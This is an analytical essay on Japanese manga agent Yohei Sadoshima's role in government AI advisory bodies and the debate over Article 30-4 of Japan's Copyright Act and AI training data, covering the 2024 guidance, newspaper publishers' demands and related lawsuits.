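# Yohei Sadoshima on generative AI training data, copyright and Japan's Article 30-4

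## Sadoshima, Article 30-4 and the 2024 guidance

Yohei Sadoshima is a Japanese manga editor and authors' agent who has advised the Japanese government on artificial intelligence since May 2023. His clients draw comics and write novels, and works like theirs are used to train generative AI systems, which produce text, pictures or video on request. Much of this training data is under copyright, but Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets developers copy most of it for training without asking or paying the owners. People in Japan have argued heatedly over the provision since about 2023, when generative AI began to improve fast.

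Sadoshima joined the publisher Kodansha in 2002. According to a profile by OSIRO (2026), a company that runs a platform for online communities, he worked at the weekly magazine *Morning* and edited *Dragon Zakura*, *Hataraki Man* and Chuya Koyama's *Space Brothers*. He left in 2012 to found Cork, an agency for creators. Hodgkins (2012) reported in *Kodansha Ex-Editor Creates Agency with Sakuran, Space Brothers Authors* that Koyama, fellow manga artists Moyoco Anno and Norifusa Mita, and three novelists backed the company from the start.

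Cork edits its authors' work, produces their e-books, manages their copyrights and looks after their fan communities and merchandise. An agent needs the law to stop people from taking an author's work without paying, but also earns money from new uses of that work. Sadoshima emphasises the new uses. In an article published by the Government of Japan, he rejected the idea that copyrights are about prohibition and protection, saying they "serve to generate profit". He expected the rules for managing copyrights to change rapidly, so that an agent's value would depend on knowing how to handle many different cases. He did not mention Article 30-4 there, but it fits poorly with his view because it allows a new use of an author's work without giving the author any income from it.

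### Two advisory bodies

The AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, first met on 11 May 2023. Jiji Press, in *AI戦略会議が初会合 岸田首相「可能性とリスクに対応」* (2023), reported that the panel would consider how to promote and regulate AI, and that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told ministry teams to speed up their work in time for the economic policy guidelines due that June. Sadoshima was the only one of the eight members from publishing, and the others were mostly academics and technology executives. Any influence the Council had came from the government's undertaking to carry its discussions into national policy and international rule-making, as shown in *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, a chart of the new arrangements from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Council could advise ministers, but only the Diet, Japan's parliament, could change the Copyright Act.

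It is unclear whether the Council formally ended, but all eight of its members attended the first meeting of a larger body, the AI Strategy Expert Panel, on 19 September 2025 (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回） 議事概要*, 2025). The AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo chaired both bodies. Sadoshima was still taking part on 26 June 2026, when he joined online to discuss the draft of a national AI plan (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要*, 2026).

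His other appointment, closer to copyright, was to the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, a thirteen-member group that the Cabinet Office set up in October 2023. Under its terms of reference, *「AI 時代の知的財産権検討会」の開催について* (2023), the group was to sort out the legal questions and then consider legal rules and other responses, including technology and "revenue return". The group used that term for passing money from AI businesses to the people whose works they used. It was to build on analysis the responsible ministries had already done. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright, attended only as an observer.

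The study group finished an interim report in spring 2024 and did not meet again until 24 October 2025. Sadoshima missed that meeting, but an official read out his comments and mentioned that he was involved in AI development work, according to the minutes (Cabinet Office, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）*, 2025). He was absent again on 18 August 2026, though the minutes still list him as a member (Cabinet Office, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）*, 2026).

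### How Article 30-4 works

Copyright law applies to training because training involves copying. Feeding a drawing into a computer reproduces it, and reproduction ordinarily needs the owner's permission even if the copy never leaves the company, as Tatsuhiro Ueno explains in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, sits on the study group with Sadoshima. An American developer can defend unlicensed copying as "fair use", a general doctrine that courts apply case by case. Japan has no such doctrine. Its Copyright Act lists the permitted uses one by one, so a developer has to find a provision that covers the copying.

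The Diet enacted an exception for computer analysis in 2009, before any other country had one, and replaced it with the broader Article 30-4 in 2018. The article lets a person use a work without permission, and its main condition is that the use has a "non-enjoyment purpose", meaning that the aim is not to enjoy, or let somebody else enjoy, the "thoughts or sentiments expressed" in the work. Aoki (2024) gives the reasoning in *General understanding on AI and copyright in Japan*: the Copyright Act protects what an owner can earn from people who want to read, watch or listen to a work, and a use that satisfies no such wish doesn't reduce those earnings.

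The Article lists three examples: testing technology for recording or otherwise exploiting works, data analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives what the work expresses. AI training falls under data analysis, which the Act defines as "extraction, comparison, classification, or other statistical analysis" of the words, sounds, images or other elements in a large number of works. The list is open-ended, so a use that matches none of the examples can still qualify if its purpose is non-enjoyment.

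Suppose a company downloads a million manga pages and trains an image generator on them. This reproduces every page, so the company needs a copyright exception. Because it wants the statistical regularities in the drawings, not the stories, the training counts as data analysis with a non-enjoyment purpose. The company may copy as much as the analysis requires, by any method, without asking or paying the artists.

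The exception applies even if the company hopes to make money or an artist has asked it not to use her pages. Ueno considers the Japanese exception more robust than its foreign counterparts because it doesn't limit who may do the analysis or why, doesn't require the developer to have lawful access to the works, and doesn't let owners opt out by objecting. He has called Japan a "paradise for machine learning". At the study group's October 2025 meeting, he also said that the Act gives owners no right to compensation for this use.

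The proviso at the end of the Article might still stop the company. It withdraws the exception where the use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", judged by the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. How much it excludes depends on how one reads the 2018 amendment. The earlier exception excluded only databases compiled for people who carry out data analysis. Ueno argues that little has changed for uses that were already lawful then, because the drafters classed non-enjoyment uses as acts that do not normally harm owners, and the Diet resolved that what the old exceptions had covered should stay covered. The opposing argument is that the present proviso does not mention databases, so other kinds of harm could count. Because a comic is not a database, whether a manga artist can rely on the proviso depends almost entirely on which reading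 is right.

### The output stage

Article 30-4 deals with copying for training. It does not protect a finished model's output, which is subject to the same infringement test as a picture drawn by hand. The two parts of that test are similarity to the earlier work and reliance on it.

Similarity means that a viewer can directly perceive the original expression of the earlier work in the later one. Shared facts and ideas do not count, and Japanese law treats an artist's style, the general manner of the drawing, as an idea. A generated picture may therefore infringe if it copies the composition and details of a particular panel, but not merely because it looks as if the same artist could have drawn it.

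Reliance means that the later work derives from the earlier one. Someone who independently creates the same thing does not infringe, and someone who once saw a work but has completely forgotten it may not infringe either. Reliance is hard to judge with AI because a model may have been trained on millions of works that its user has never heard of. A government committee was already divided over the question in 2017. Some members held that a work's presence in the training data should be enough to establish reliance, because otherwise people could use AI to copy works without liability. Others argued that training breaks a work up into numerical parameters that carry its ideas but not its expression, and that treating reliance as automatic would leave no room for independent creation.

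### The guidance of March 2024

The official interpretation of these rules came from the Legal Subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, and not from either of Sadoshima's bodies. Ueno was a member of the subcommittee, which met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024, received 24,938 public comments on its draft, and published its report on 15 March 2024.

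The subcommittee largely sided with copyright owners on reliance. If the training data included a work and the model produces something similar, reliance is generally presumed, even if the user did not know the work existed. The user can argue in response that the system has technical safeguards that prevent it from reproducing works in its training data. It is still unclear what would satisfy a court on that point.

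The subcommittee narrowed Article 30-4 at the training stage by excluding training in which the developer has an enjoyment purpose alongside the analysis. The main example is fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of works) to make the model reproduce original expression from those works. Outputs that overlap with the training works do not ordinarily show that the developer had such a purpose, but the subcommittee accepted that overlaps which occur "remarkably frequently" may be one sign of it. The word "remarkably" is there because Ueno warned in January 2024 that, without it, developers might feel obliged to prevent every frequent overlap before they could rely on the exception.

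Some lawyers reject the idea of a mixed purpose. Matsushita (2025), in *機械学習への著作権法 30 条の 4の適用について*, argues that no human perceives anything during machine learning, so there is nothing to enjoy, and that copyright owners lose nothing by a broad exception because they can sue over infringing output. Ueno defends the subcommittee by pointing to the structure of the Act. Article 47-5 separately permits minor, incidental display of works alongside the results of a search or analysis, and it would have little point if Article 30-4 already covered training meant to reproduce those works. Ueno's reading of the statute seems better, but Matsushita's practical point still holds, because an artist who can prove a mixed purpose will often already be able to point to an infringing picture.

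The subcommittee applied the proviso to databases sold for analysis, the only case on which everyone agreed. In its example, a publisher shows articles on its website and also sells access to the same material organised for computer analysis. A developer who avoids the fee by scraping the web pages may in effect copy the database, in which case the exception may not apply.

The subcommittee then considered technical blocks on crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. A block alone does not make the proviso apply. Together with the owner's past sales or licences, it can be evidence that the owner plans to sell a database for analysis, and a developer who bypasses the block and collects the pages in bulk may then be damaging that future market. The resulting claim concerns the copyright in the database, not in the individual articles or pictures. Ueno thinks the Agency for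 Cultural Affairs blurred this distinction when it told owners, in a July 2024 checklist, that they could prevent unauthorised training by having their works sold as part of a training dataset. On his reading, an illustrator who did so would still have no claim based on her own drawings.

The subcommittee used stronger language about pirated copies but added little legal restriction. It wrote that developers should strictly avoid collecting training data from sites they know to carry infringing copies, and that a business that does so knowingly may, depending on the circumstances, be liable for infringing output its system later generates. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the study group, told its October 2025 meeting that training on pirated material, or ignoring robots.txt (the file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay away), is not necessarily unlawful on that ground alone. Yoshiyuki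 Tamura, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, defended that position. He argued that the internet is full of old films, pictures and texts that someone uploaded without permission and whose owners have vanished or do not care, and that a rule against all of it would cover far more than piracy.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs' *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024) does not bind courts. In their cover note, the members describe it as their view at the time of publication, without legal force, and say it does not definitively assess any existing AI system. They promise to review it as cases accumulate and the technology develops. The secretariat had suggested keeping the word "draft" in the title. The members could not agree on whether the proviso protects a creator against a model trained only on that creator's works, so they recorded both opinions.

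### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The official changes since then have mostly concerned disclosure. In May 2025 the Diet passed a law to promote the development and use of AI. The study group spent the next year on a code of principles under which AI businesses would publish an outline of their training data and their steps to protect intellectual property, or explain why they do not. Businesses can withhold trade secrets, and the code has no legal force. On 18 August 2026 the members approved its direction and left the final wording to their chairman. Officials planned to publish the code that summer and were aiming for it to take effect around autumn. Sekiguchi (2026) reported in *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* that the government's annual plan also called for stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights.

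A disclosure code does not change Article 30-4, but it could make the existing limits easier to enforce. Atsushi Okada made this argument in October 2025, saying that however finely lawyers interpret the exceptions, copyright owners have little chance of using their rights if they cannot find out what went into a model. The code is weak because it depends on businesses volunteering information, and in August 2026 Okada doubted that many would answer an owner who was about to sue them. An official replied that the government would have to consider legislation if experience showed it was needed.

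Newer image models have made part of the 2024 discussion out of date. Kiyoshi Shin, who teaches at Digital Hollywood University and runs an AI games company, told the study group that the subcommittee and the group's own interim report had assumed an imitator would need to fine-tune a model on an artist's works. By autumn 2025, newer models could redraw the figure from a single picture consistently in other poses, with no further training. The mixed-purpose rule depends on the developer's aim when copying works for training, so it has much less effect on a general-purpose model whose user supplies the picture.

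Japanese courts had given little guidance by then. Yosuke Okada, who heads the AI company ABEJA, told the same meeting that there were few concrete precedents, though Atsushi Okada noted that closely watched lawsuits had begun to appear in Japan. CRIC's *生成 AI の機械学習に関する裁判例から学習する（まなぶ）こと* (2026) announced a February 2026 lecture by Koji Okumura of Keio University, another member of the study group, on what foreign rulings about AI training might mean for the Japanese debate. The programme included the American cases against Anthropic and Meta and the theory of market dilution, under which AI output can harm authors by flooding the market for their kind of work even if it copies none of their expression.

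## The AI Strategy Council in May 2023: existing copyright law as a fair balance

At the AI Strategy Council's second meeting, on 26 May 2023, a member told ministers that Japanese copyright law was already very well balanced because it supported AI innovation and also protected creators. This was nearly ten months before the copyright subcommittee published its guidance. The speaker was very probably Sadoshima, but the official summary, *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), paraphrases the discussion without naming speakers, so the attribution depends on the order and subject of the remarks.

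### Who made the remarks

The Council lists its members in Japanese alphabetical order, and the remarks in the summary follow the same order, except that the chair seems to have spoken last. Comments on international guidelines come first, then a lawyer's on forms of regulation, then a researcher's on building large models. These match the first three names on the list: Arisa Ema, Atsushi Okada and Yoshihiro Kawahara. The fourth member, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, joined only for a closed session later that evening. Sadoshima is fifth, and the next three remarks are on copyright.

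After them, a speaker discusses Japan's trade deficit in IT services and its shortage of computing power, which fits the sixth member, Kunihiro Tanaka, who runs the data-centre company Sakura Internet. This speaker also says he had just been listening to the point about training AI on Japanese works, so he didn't make it himself.

The subject of the copyright remarks also fits Sadoshima, the only member from publishing. They concern manga, novels and the companies that do business on authors' behalf. *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the summary of the first meeting on 11 May, has a comment about creators at the same place, directly before remarks by a speaker, presumably Tanaka, who mentions taking his own company public 18 years earlier.

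Sadoshima was the only member at the ministers' session on 26 May who did not submit a written paper, so there is none to check the remark against. Nobody appears to have published an account that names the speaker. The officials who wrote the summary could in principle have moved a remark, but no other member who was present fits both its place in the summary and its subject.

### The three remarks

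Sadoshima began by predicting that generative AI would change copyright considerably. AI sometimes assists a creator and sometimes produces the content alone, with many gradations in between, so he expected it to be very hard to say where copyright begins. Copyright protects what people now call creativity, and he thought that if AI changes the meaning of that word, the long-term argument will be about what counts as a work.

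He then described the existing law as balanced and explained why people had so far understood it properly. Manga artists and novelists own their copyrights, he said, but companies with legal departments handle the business side. In future, more individuals would publish without a company behind them. Few would understand copyright correctly, and some would allege infringement on social media where there was none. He asked how to teach people about copyright and prevent needless disputes, while helping them make good work with AI. He returned to such accusations in October, when he spoke about young creators at the study group's first meeting.

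He ended by warning that Japan's content industry could lose its lead. Because Japan leads the world in several kinds of content, he said, people there are very careful of creators' feelings about AI training on their work. Meanwhile, foreign AI companies might train on far more Japanese work and be the first to make content with the qualities that make Japanese work appealing.

### Balanced law and bargaining power

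"Balanced" is a defensible description of the statute. Someone who thinks copyright should cover only expression that reaches an audience could reasonably call it fair to leave training unrestricted and give creators a claim only over infringing output.

But this arrangement gives a creator very little to bargain with. She can't negotiate a price unless she can refuse to let her work be used for training, and under Article 30-4 she normally can't refuse. Her claim over infringing output helps her only if she finds the output and can afford to pursue the claim.

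Sadoshima's own explanation, that the system had worked because companies supported individual authors, suggests the same weakness. A creator without a legal department may, as he feared, allege an infringement that never happened. She may also miss a real one or drop a good claim because of the cost, but the summary records no comment from him on that. Unlike Cork's authors, who have an agent for this, an illustrator who posts her own work online usually has nobody to help her.

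Creators were already complaining about AI image generators by then. On 29 March 2023 the office of Taro Yamada, a member of parliament, presented a collection of messages about them. One person wrote that apparent infringements of copyright and of authors' moral rights, which protect an author's name and the integrity of the work, were frequent. Some of those allegations may have been mistaken in the way Sadoshima described. But the same person also called the amended Copyright Act, which took effect in January 2019 and introduced Article 30-4, inadequate and ambiguous. Others objected that image generators were making money while the tens of thousands of people whose pictures had gone into them received nothing. These people object to the law itself, so teaching them the law would not answer their complaints.

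Another member, whose remark appears at Okada's place in the summary among the comments on regulation, also called the law balanced that day but drew a different conclusion. He considered the approach of the recent copyright amendments sound in principle, but asked whether the law was having the effects its drafters intended and whether guidelines should clarify it to prevent abuse. He was also open to discussing a framework for paying content holders without requiring proof of infringement in each case, though he did not think Japan should introduce one immediately and acknowledged that existing compensation schemes had problems. Sadoshima's remarks, as summarised, contain no such proposal. But someone can consider the existing law balanced and still support paying creators, so calling it balanced doesn't show that he opposed payment.

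An unnamed member of the study group also disliked talk of a "balance" between AI progress and the protection of rights, according to the Cabinet Office's digest of the group's first two meetings. The member preferred that both be described as aims that serve industrial competitiveness.

### The argument from foreign competition

Sadoshima seems to have held an earlier, more open-ended version of this argument. On 11 May, the speaker at his place said that AI could not yet replace creators but was already cutting their working hours and giving them much more room to refine their work. Since people everywhere could use the same tools, he could not tell whether Japanese creators would benefit most or whether creators elsewhere would overtake them. Article 30-4 does not address that worry, because artists in other countries can use AI to draw faster whatever Japan decides about training data.

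By 26 May Sadoshima was worried about foreign AI companies, a concern to which the rules on training are relevant. But Article 30-4 was not holding Japanese companies back. He described them as showing restraint out of consideration for creators, which a company can start or stop doing without any change to the statute. His warning therefore gives no obvious reason to loosen the law.

A comment from that September helps explain it. According to *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the summary of the Council's fifth meeting, an unnamed speaker said that many people in industries facing great change from AI wanted to use it but held back for fear of an online backlash. The speaker thought simple guidelines on which uses were fine would help more than regulation. This was probably Sadoshima, though the evidence is weaker than for May because the members spoke only roughly in the reverse of their listed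 order. If the remark is his, his main concern was that social pressure would stop Japanese creators and companies from doing things the law allowed.

Others drew bolder conclusions from the need to compete. The speaker after Sadoshima on 26 May said the point about training was a reason for Japan to build its own AI, with more researchers and computing power. In comments on the subcommittee's draft guidance, JANE (2024), a business association, argued that Japan should make the fullest use of Article 30-4. It said competitive AI needs a virtuous circle in which creators keep producing good work and developers keep training on it.

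The circle leaves out creators' income. If developers pay nothing to train on creators' work and their products take some of the creators' customers, the supply of good new work may shrink. Free training also gives Japanese developers no advantage over foreign ones. Article 30-4 applies to developers of any nationality, so a richer American company can copy the same pages and train a larger model.

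A better argument for leaving training unrestricted is that Japanese copyright law generally governs only copying in Japan. A new duty to obtain consent would burden a company training in Tokyo, while one training in California would remain under American law. If foreign developers use the works anyway, Japanese artists gain little and Japanese developers fall further behind. This is a serious objection to Japan adopting a consent rule alone, and Sadoshima's warning fits it well. The objection is weaker to the extent that Japan can apply its law to foreign companies when they offer their products to Japanese users, or that other countries adopt similar rules.

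Licensed training could also serve his purpose. A publisher or agent can supply a developer with clean, high-resolution files, information about each work, and drawings that never appeared online. A Japanese company with good relations in the industry might get such material before its foreign rivals and build a better model. The model would also cause less resentment, which would ease the backlash problem. But negotiating with many owners is slow and costs money, and a competitor can avoid both by downloading the published pages, so licensing keeps Japan ahead only if the extra material is worth more than the delay.

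OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, launched in October 2025, is a partial test. In a joint statement on 31 October, which the manga publisher Akita Shoten posted, members of Japan's content industry said that some of Sora 2's images and videos appeared to rely on and resemble famous works. They objected that the service could generate such material unless the owner explicitly opted out. OpenAI's chief had suggested on social media that the company would move to opt-in, but the signatories could not confirm this was company policy, and they expected other companies to release similar systems.

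Sadoshima had foreseen that a foreign company might exploit the appeal of established works before the domestic industry did. It is much less clear that Japanese caution was to blame. If a Tokyo company had trained a video model on the same works two years earlier, their owners would have faced two unlicensed systems and had the same complaint about consent. Japan's AI industry might have gained from that, but Japanese authors would have gained only if the company paid them or gave them better tools.

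The competition argument supports moving quickly and weighs against a strict rule that binds only Japanese developers. It doesn't settle whether training should be free or licensed, because that depends on whose lead Japan is trying to keep. Sadoshima spoke of the advantage of the industry as a whole, which in some sense includes both his authors and AI developers, but the two groups are on opposite sides of any negotiation over training data.

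### The Council's summary of issues

The Council published its conclusions on the day of the second meeting in *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a provisional summary of the issues that AI raised for government. The eight members, including Sadoshima, are named as contributors, and they settled the final wording in the closed session that evening. Nothing identifies who wrote which passage, so the text shows what Sadoshima was willing to endorse but can't be read as his personal opinion.

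Copyright infringement is sixth of the seven risks listed in the document. The others are leaks of confidential information, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, problems in schools and unemployment. The members noted that AI may generate works similar to existing ones. They wrote that as the use of AI spreads, an individual copyright owner could face so many infringements that the disputes become difficult to resolve. They added that AI makes video production more efficient, and called the protection and use of creators' rights an important issue.

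This concern about creators having too many valid claims to enforce is close to the reverse of Sadoshima's worry at the meeting that creators would make false accusations. Both can happen at once, and a large number of real infringements would make it harder to tell valid claims from false ones. But in the joint text the members recognised the enforcement problem, which is missing from Sadoshima's remarks, and they did not call copyright law balanced.

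The members first advised the government to explain the existing law carefully to the public, which is where Sadoshima would have begun. They then asked it to work out with experts when AI output counts as a work, which was his question about authorship, and when using that output infringes copyright. They also asked when training on works unreasonably harms the owners' interests, using the language of the proviso to Article 30-4. By including that question, they treated the limit on free training as unsettled, even though one of them had just told ministers that the law was in good order.

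On unemployment, the members observed that generative AI might put people out of work in image production and other creative jobs. Copyright gives no remedy to an illustrator who loses commissions to an AI system that copies none of her pictures, so she can be worse off even if the law balances the interests of developers and copyright owners well.

The members' approach to competitiveness differed from Sadoshima's warning. They considered failure to use AI a risk because Japan's digital trade deficit, by then said to be 4 trillion yen, could grow and foreign suppliers could cut off their services. They saw content as a field where Japan might lead by combining its strengths with AI. For training data, however, they recommended opening up public institutions' data, with attention to copyright, and having national research institutes collect more material in Japanese. They did not propose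 that Japanese companies hurry to train on manga and novels before foreigners did.

In the document, the members asked the government to avoid excessive regulation and to start by getting developers to obey the laws and guidelines already in force. They also wanted a response wherever existing law proved insufficient. Some readers abroad nevertheless took the document for a call to regulate. The trade magazine *World Intellectual Property Review* ran the headline *Japan govt warned of risks posed by lack of AI regulation* (2023).

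In the Intellectual Property Promotion Plan of 9 June 2023, the Cabinet Office committed to considering what copyright measures were needed, taking into account both the development of AI and the protection of creators. Officials reported on the plan to the Council on 26 June, at a meeting Sadoshima attended. The copyright subcommittee then discussed training and infringement on 26 July and 5 September, according to the National Law Review's *Japanese Government Identified Issues Related to AI and Copyrights* (2023).

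## The study group in late 2023: younger creators and the newspapers' demand for consent

Sadoshima's views are easier to establish from October 2023 onward, because the Cabinet Office published the study group's minutes with the speakers' names. He spoke at the group's first three meetings. He admitted more openly than in May that AI could harm creators, but he doubted that a rule requiring consent for training would work for long.

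### How artists use AI

According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, on 4 October, Sadoshima thought people arguing about infringement wrongly imagined that AI art was made by typing a single prompt and getting a finished illustration. He expected illustrations made that way to lose their commercial value and influence as the tools spread, until they differed little from fan art.

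The artists he knew instead worked in several rounds, drawing something, having an AI tool refine it, then reworking the result and passing it to another tool. Some work at Cork had taken about a month, which was too slow for a weekly serial. The point of using AI there was that the same quality might be possible in a week, not that a weekly chapter could be finished in a day. He rejected the common assumption that work made with AI must be less creative.

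Akihiro Hino, who runs the games company Level-5, described a similar process on 11 December, according to the minutes. For an illustration marking the 15th anniversary of its *Inazuma Eleven* series, layouts came from both his staff and an AI tool. The company chose one of the AI layouts and a person redrew it. Hino said Level-5 generally kept AI output out of its finished products because the law was unsettled. The minutes do not list Sadoshima as absent, but they contain no remark from him.

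These working methods affect whether an artist owns the result. An official from the Agency for Cultural Affairs told the December meeting that a picture an AI makes on its own has no copyright, but that copyright can arise if a person contributes creatively, for instance through specific instructions or repeated exchanges with the tool. An artist who redraws the picture between rounds has a much better claim to copyright than someone who types one prompt.

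Police have since accepted a copyright claim based on prompts alone. *Japan Trends and Developments* (Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya, 2026) describes a November 2025 case in which a man was accused of reproducing images that someone else had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The maker said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The police treated the images as the maker's copyright works and referred the case to prosecutors, though no Japanese court had yet recognised copyright in AI output.

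None of this settles whether training should require consent. Sadoshima had a good answer to people who think AI users contribute nothing, but the artists whose drawings were used to train the model object that the company didn't ask them. That objection applies even if the person using the model deserves copyright in the resulting picture.

### Rules for new creators

Sadoshima also spoke about teenagers who make and publish work every day with AI, smartphones and other tools. He said some had suddenly faced accusations of infringement and withdrawn everything they had published. He thought his generation and theirs had very different ideas of what was normal. He gave no names or examples, so it is impossible to tell whether the accusers were right.

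In May he had expected such disputes to arise because people misunderstood a law he considered balanced. In October he seemed less sure that the law suited the way young people work. He wanted rules for new creators who use AI, as well as a debate about training on existing creators' work. He thought this meant asking again what creativity is and what copyright is for. Atsushi Okada suggested a similar discussion in December. He said a law that protects expression but not ideas may no longer be suitable if people increasingly supply the ideas while AI turns them into pictures or text.

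Sadoshima did not say what the rules for new creators should be. Article 30-4 already helps the companies that build their tools. A young artist faces her own legal risk later, when she publishes a picture that resembles someone else's. Under the 2024 guidance, a court would generally presume reliance on the other picture if it was in the model's training data, and she usually can't find out what that data included. Microsoft told the study group in November that it would defend business customers of its Copilot assistant against copyright claims, but a teenager working alone is unlikely to have such a promise.

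Some rules that protect existing creators would therefore help new ones too. If developers disclosed their training data, an artist accused of copying could check whether her tool was trained on the other picture. If they trained under licences that also covered output, she would have less to fear from an accidental resemblance. She also owns copyright in her own work, which a developer may use to train the next model. Her interests conflict with those of established artists mainly if licensing makes the tools more expensive or less capable, since either would hurt her most.

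### Tracing influence in music

Sadoshima next spoke on 18 October, although the chair had announced that he would be absent. He questioned JASRAC, the society that collects royalties for Japanese songwriters and music publishers. According to the minutes, JASRAC wanted songwriters to have a choice about whether their works were used for training, and it wanted developers to disclose the works they used. It also wanted the law to make it easier to prove that AI output relied on an existing work, and to punish people who falsely claim authorship of AI output.

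Sadoshima, whose agency represents a musician, welcomed JASRAC's interest in sharing AI revenue with creators. But he feared that if someone built a system to decide which earlier works a song relied on, people could also apply it to songs written without AI and find unpaid debts everywhere. He called this opening a "Pandora's box". He said new artists often begin under the heavy influence of one creator, and that helping them find their own originality can take decades.

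This objection is strong against paying people according to resemblance, but much weaker against an ordinary licence fee. JASRAC's representative, Motoharu Kawabe, replied that the fee would depend on which works a developer used and how. A developer can pay for copying a song into its training data without anyone measuring how much that song influenced the output. JASRAC would still have to divide the money among its members, but it already does that for other uses of music.

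Sadoshima then described a case that consent would not solve. A highly original musician refuses to let anyone train on her work, but an unscrupulous engineer gets an AI system to make music that sounds just like hers without infringing her copyright, and collects the income. Sadoshima asked whether any technology or country's law prevented this, and Kawabe knew of none. A right to refuse training protects particular songs but not the general sound of a musician's work. The example also shows Sadoshima recognised that a creator can lose her living to AI even if nobody infringes her copyright, a harm he had not mentioned in May, when he worried about false accusations.

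### The newspapers' demand

On 7 November the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association told the study group that developers were taking its members' articles without paying and that Article 30-4 left publishers generally unable to refuse. According to the minutes, it said newspapers can ask crawler operators not to collect their articles, but operators may ignore the request, and newspapers have no control over other sites that quote the articles. The association also argued that the proviso already applied, because publishers sell article databases for computer analysis and unpaid training on their articles damages that market.

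It ultimately wanted the Diet to amend Article 30-4. Until then, it wanted officials to clarify the proviso quickly. It also asked for a system that would either let owners refuse training (opt-out) or require developers to get permission first (opt-in), with compliance required by law. Fukuyama, a representative from the *Asahi Shimbun*, said AI companies should stop taking articles through the back door and come to the front door to buy them.

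Microsoft had argued against such a law earlier that afternoon. It said language models need large amounts of data, and that restricting it would make their answers less accurate and more biased. It added that owners who objected could use technical blocks. Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer on the study group, asked how widely developers respected those blocks. Microsoft could not tell him, because OpenAI had trained the models behind its products.

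The newspapers' own evidence had a different weakness. In their most striking example, more than half of an answer from Microsoft's Bing search service matched a *Yomiuri Shimbun* article. Fukui pointed out that Bing had probably searched the web, found the article and passed it to the AI to summarise, which would happen even if the model had never been trained on the article. The example therefore concerned Article 47-5's limits on displaying works, not Article 30-4.

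The newspapers accepted this, though Fukuyama maintained that taking articles for training was a separate wrong. Fukui replied that anyone seeking to change Article 30-4 would need examples of its abuse, or the debate would make no progress. He was right about the Bing example, because a consent rule for training would not stop a search service from summarising an article it had just retrieved. But the examples he wanted are hard to produce because, as the association had told the meeting, only the AI companies know in detail what they use.

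Even the search examples were hard to reproduce. Kiyoshi Shin entered some of the association's queries during the meeting and got different results. One Bing answer now drew on only two lines of the article. Another, which the association had traced to a *Nikkei* story, seemed to rely mainly on a Fuji Television report. The companies may have changed their systems, or the answers may simply vary, but either way a publisher that wants to sue needs to save its evidence early.

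### Would a consent rule last?

Sadoshima told the newspapers that their demand was reasonable as things stood. He said Cork, which made manga and novels, would also be in trouble if AI kept learning from its works and people freely produced similar ones. But he thought a rule that worked for only six months or a year was no good. In five or ten years, he expected, many individuals would be using accurately fine-tuned models. Publishers might be able to negotiate with Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, but he thought nobody could now stop individuals from altering models, training them on whatever they chose and offering services with them. He asked the newspapers what future they had in mind.

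This is his clearest statement on consent from the period. He doubted that the proposed rule could be applied to small operators, but he did not say that large companies should be free to train without permission or that publishers had no right to payment.

Fukuyama called the point perceptive. He said thousands or tens of thousands of developers were already building on the big companies' models. Newspapers would deal with misuse when they found it, he said, as *Nikkei* had recently done with a self-described news site that used AI to combine articles. But he thought it most important to regulate the source, by law or something close to it.

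This answer is stronger than it may have seemed, because individuals who fine-tune a model usually start with one that somebody else built. AI Picasso, a Japanese start-up, had told the study group in October that training a base image model takes hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, while fine-tuning may take tens of thousands. A consent rule enforced only against the developers of base models would therefore still cover most of the copying. Sadoshima expected negotiation with these companies to be possible, and a legal duty to obtain consent would give publishers leverage.

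Large companies can also respond to individual creators when they choose to. Microsoft said living artists could report their names and have its image generator restrict pictures associated with those names. This control applies to output and doesn't require artists' consent to training, but it makes it harder to argue that a company of that size can't practically deal with individual creators.

Sadoshima's objection is much stronger when the harm comes from fine-tuning. A manga artist may care little that a base model was trained on her work along with that of millions of other people, but care a great deal if a hobbyist then fine-tunes it on her complete works. Anyone can already run Stable Diffusion on a home computer, and a new law would not remove the copies people have. A consent rule would give her a claim against the hobbyist, but she would have to identify him to pursue it.

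But enforcing the existing law against individuals is hard too. The 2024 guidance already puts some fine-tuning outside Article 30-4, and publishing an infringing picture was unlawful long before AI, yet people can do both from home. If this difficulty were enough reason to reject a consent rule, it would also count against the protections that Sadoshima had called balanced in May. The difficulty is a reason to expect less from any rule, and perhaps to concentrate on the companies that supply the models or host the results, but it does not show that large developers should be exempt.

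Hino made a more challenging argument in December. He said the most powerful AI would be trained on all the best works, so if the law restricted training, somebody would build it illegally and have the best tool. He preferred to leave training as free as possible and check the output for infringement. He also doubted that AI could invent new characters without learning from Doraemon, Pikachu or his own company's Jibanyan. His argument is more credible because he was willing to include his own character, but an illegal model would be difficult to sell to a company like Level-5, which was already cautious about using output from legal ones.

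Developers who train AI lawfully abroad are a bigger problem for the newspapers. Fukuyama conceded that improving Japanese copyright law might not help control Microsoft or Google, and suggested rules that apply to foreign companies, as the European Union's data protection law does.

### The newspapers go to court

Three of Japan's largest newspaper groups have since sued an American company that runs an AI search service, announcing the cases in August 2025. The *Asahi Shimbun* and *Nikkei* sued together, and three companies in the Yomiuri group filed a separate suit. As Tosaki and colleagues report, both sets of plaintiffs allege that the company copied their articles, including paywalled ones, onto its servers without permission and repeatedly gave users answers containing material from them. They want the court to stop this and claim around 2.2 billion yen (about 14 million dollars) in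 damages in both cases.

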